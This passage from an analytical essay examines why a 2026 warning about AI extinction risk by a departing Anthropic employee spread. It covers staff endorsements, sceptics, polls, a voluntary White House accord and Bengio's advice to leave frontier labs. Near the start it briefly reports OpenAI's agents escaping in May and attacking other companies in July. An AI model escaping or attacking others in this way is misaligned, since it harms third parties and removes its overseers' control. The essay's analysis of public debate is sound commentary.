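Faster progress and the summer's incidents had been changing people's minds before Coxon resigned. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post marking a year since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the first escapes of OpenAI's agents to May and their first attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, and METR found in late August that it was worse than the company had first implied. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had asked the American government to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" AI.

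Amodei, Hubinger and Christiano all cite recent progress as a reason for their concern, and Amodei adds the Hugging Face attack. Researchers also told Huo (2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*) that companies were racing while safety fell behind. The order of events supports these explanations, although people aren't always right about why they changed their minds.

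The July letter counts against paddo's theory, though. It had more signatories than Coxon had backers, and some were more senior, yet it drew far less attention. Endorsement by senior staff therefore can't have been enough on its own. One difference is that the letter was about pacing, while Coxon wrote about everyone dying, which gives some support to Soares's advice to speak plainly.

Coxon also had help spreading his thread. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Paddo calls this an ordinary press embargo. It helps explain the thread's reach, though it doesn't make the claims less true. The newsletter Interconnects gave a simpler reason, that fear sells and that Coxon had stumbled into a "powder keg" he knew nothing about.

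Anger about data centres had helped to fill it. Lichtenberg notes that public opinion turned against them in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's resignation. People who already resent an AI company over their electricity bills may be more willing to believe that it is also endangering their lives.

Cynics preferred to explain the endorsements by Anthropic's coming share sale. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before the listing, for either a communications gaffe or "fear marketing". The theory fits most of the people involved poorly, since Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, Hinton had none to sell, and Clark and Pachocki worked for a competitor. A listing also gives a company a legal reason for candour, because investors can sue if it hides a known risk from them. Nolan points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose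 risks, perhaps including existential ones, in their prospectuses.

It seems most likely that progress and the incidents changed some minds, and that Coxon and Hubinger then made it easier for others to speak to a public already hostile to the industry. We can't tell from one episode how much each cause contributed. The best test of distancing would be to rerun the week with Hubinger calling Coxon a doomer, which is impossible. X could help a little by publishing hourly view counts, which would show whether the post spread faster after Hubinger's reply. Anonymous surveys of staff at AI companies, repeated every few months, would help more, because they would show whether private fears had grown or people had only started to admit them.

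### Sceptics and opponents

Newton (2026), whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the mainstream had largely dismissed extinction as a fantasy, partly because AI companies are flawed messengers. If distrust of the companies was the obstacle, a warning from somebody who had just given up his shares should have persuaded more sceptics than one from a chief executive.

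Senator Ted Cruz is the best example from that week of an opponent who listened to an undiluted warning. He had argued that regulation would put the United States behind China, but within about two days he called the risk "scary as hell." That doesn't mean he will support a bill, since politicians often say things when a subject goes viral that they don't act on later.

David Sacks used Coxon's post to argue that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims, but the listing went ahead. He had accused the company of fear-mongering a year earlier, and now he could cite its own staff's fears against it.

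The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told a defence conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the potential harms. Michael was not a neutral judge of Anthropic, since his department was fighting the company in court over limits on the military use of its models. He said in the same week that about 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved elsewhere.

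Gary Marcus doubted the claim itself. He considered cyber-attacks and disinformation serious risks but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. Two weeks later he still wanted a national AI agency and perhaps a pause of several years. Putting the chance of extinction near zero evidently didn't stop him from asking for stronger measures than Amodei did.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his concern came second to his business, calling him "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also objected to embedding evaluators at Anthropic, because the company was inviting them in, whereas governments force banks to accept supervisors in their offices. He argued that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that evaluators whom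 the company pays well will depend on it. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

This objection is strong against the voluntary version of Amodei's first step but weaker against his whole plan. He also calls on governments to require the same of other companies, and in June he had asked for a regulator that could block unsafe models. Karpf is therefore less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But in September only the voluntary part existed, and it came from the company it was supposed to check.

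### Polls

Little polling exists to show how the warnings affected public opinion. The Argument's poll in May and June, in which 27% of voters thought human extinction from AI likely, provides a baseline, but no pollster seems to have repeated the question since Coxon's post.

The poll would be easy to repeat. With about 3,000 voters in each poll, a change of more than roughly 2 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance. But a second poll couldn't isolate Coxon's effect, because voters also heard about the Hugging Face attack and experienced an election campaign in the months between the polls.

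Other surveys from before the post mostly concern data centres. Lichtenberg cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% said building them rapidly was not a good thing and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. In Gallup and Economist/YouGov polls, at least 71% opposed having one nearby. These figures describe the audience Coxon reached, but people can object to a data centre without thinking about extinction.

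### From "hoax" to accord

President Trump at first sided with the sceptics. On the weekend of Amodei's essay he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

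Fifteen days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Nvidia joined even though its head, Jensen Huang, had put the chance of doomsday at 0% that same September.

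Moderates typically ask for outside audits, so they could claim the accord as a success. Radicals could claim some credit too, because Bernie Sanders had unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence six days before the signing, and a government facing a demand for a ban may find auditors more attractive. But Trump also had an election coming in November, and the industry was asking for some kind of framework. Nobody has produced evidence of what persuaded him. The accord is voluntary, so Karpf's objection to evaluators whom the company chooses and pays may also apply to the accord's auditors.

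The accord's name may matter in later arguments. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", though the order didn't change AI's legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). If the government uses the campaigners' word for any chatbot, a proposal to ban superintelligence will sound like a proposal to ban chatbots.

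### Bengio's advice to staff

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His best-known estimate of the risk of catastrophe, 20% in 2023, is lower than Amodei's 25%, but his advice was much more radical than anything Amodei had proposed.

It also conflicts with the strategy that Shlegeris recommends, which depends on people inside the companies listening to outsiders and acting on what they hear. The events of September give each side some support. Coxon attracted attention by leaving, but people believed him largely because Hubinger and Marks had stayed and could confirm what he said. If everyone who was worried had already left, the companies could have dismissed him as a disgruntled former employee who had been there for four months. But Hubinger's candour didn't stop Anthropic from building the next model, and his work helps the company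 look responsible while it does so.

Much depends on how many would leave. A single safety researcher is easy to replace, possibly with somebody less careful. If several hundred left together, a company might struggle to continue as before, but each of them would have to trust the others to leave too. This is Granovetter's problem again, with salaries at stake as well as reputations. Coxon had asked his former colleagues for something easier, which was to consider whether to put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".
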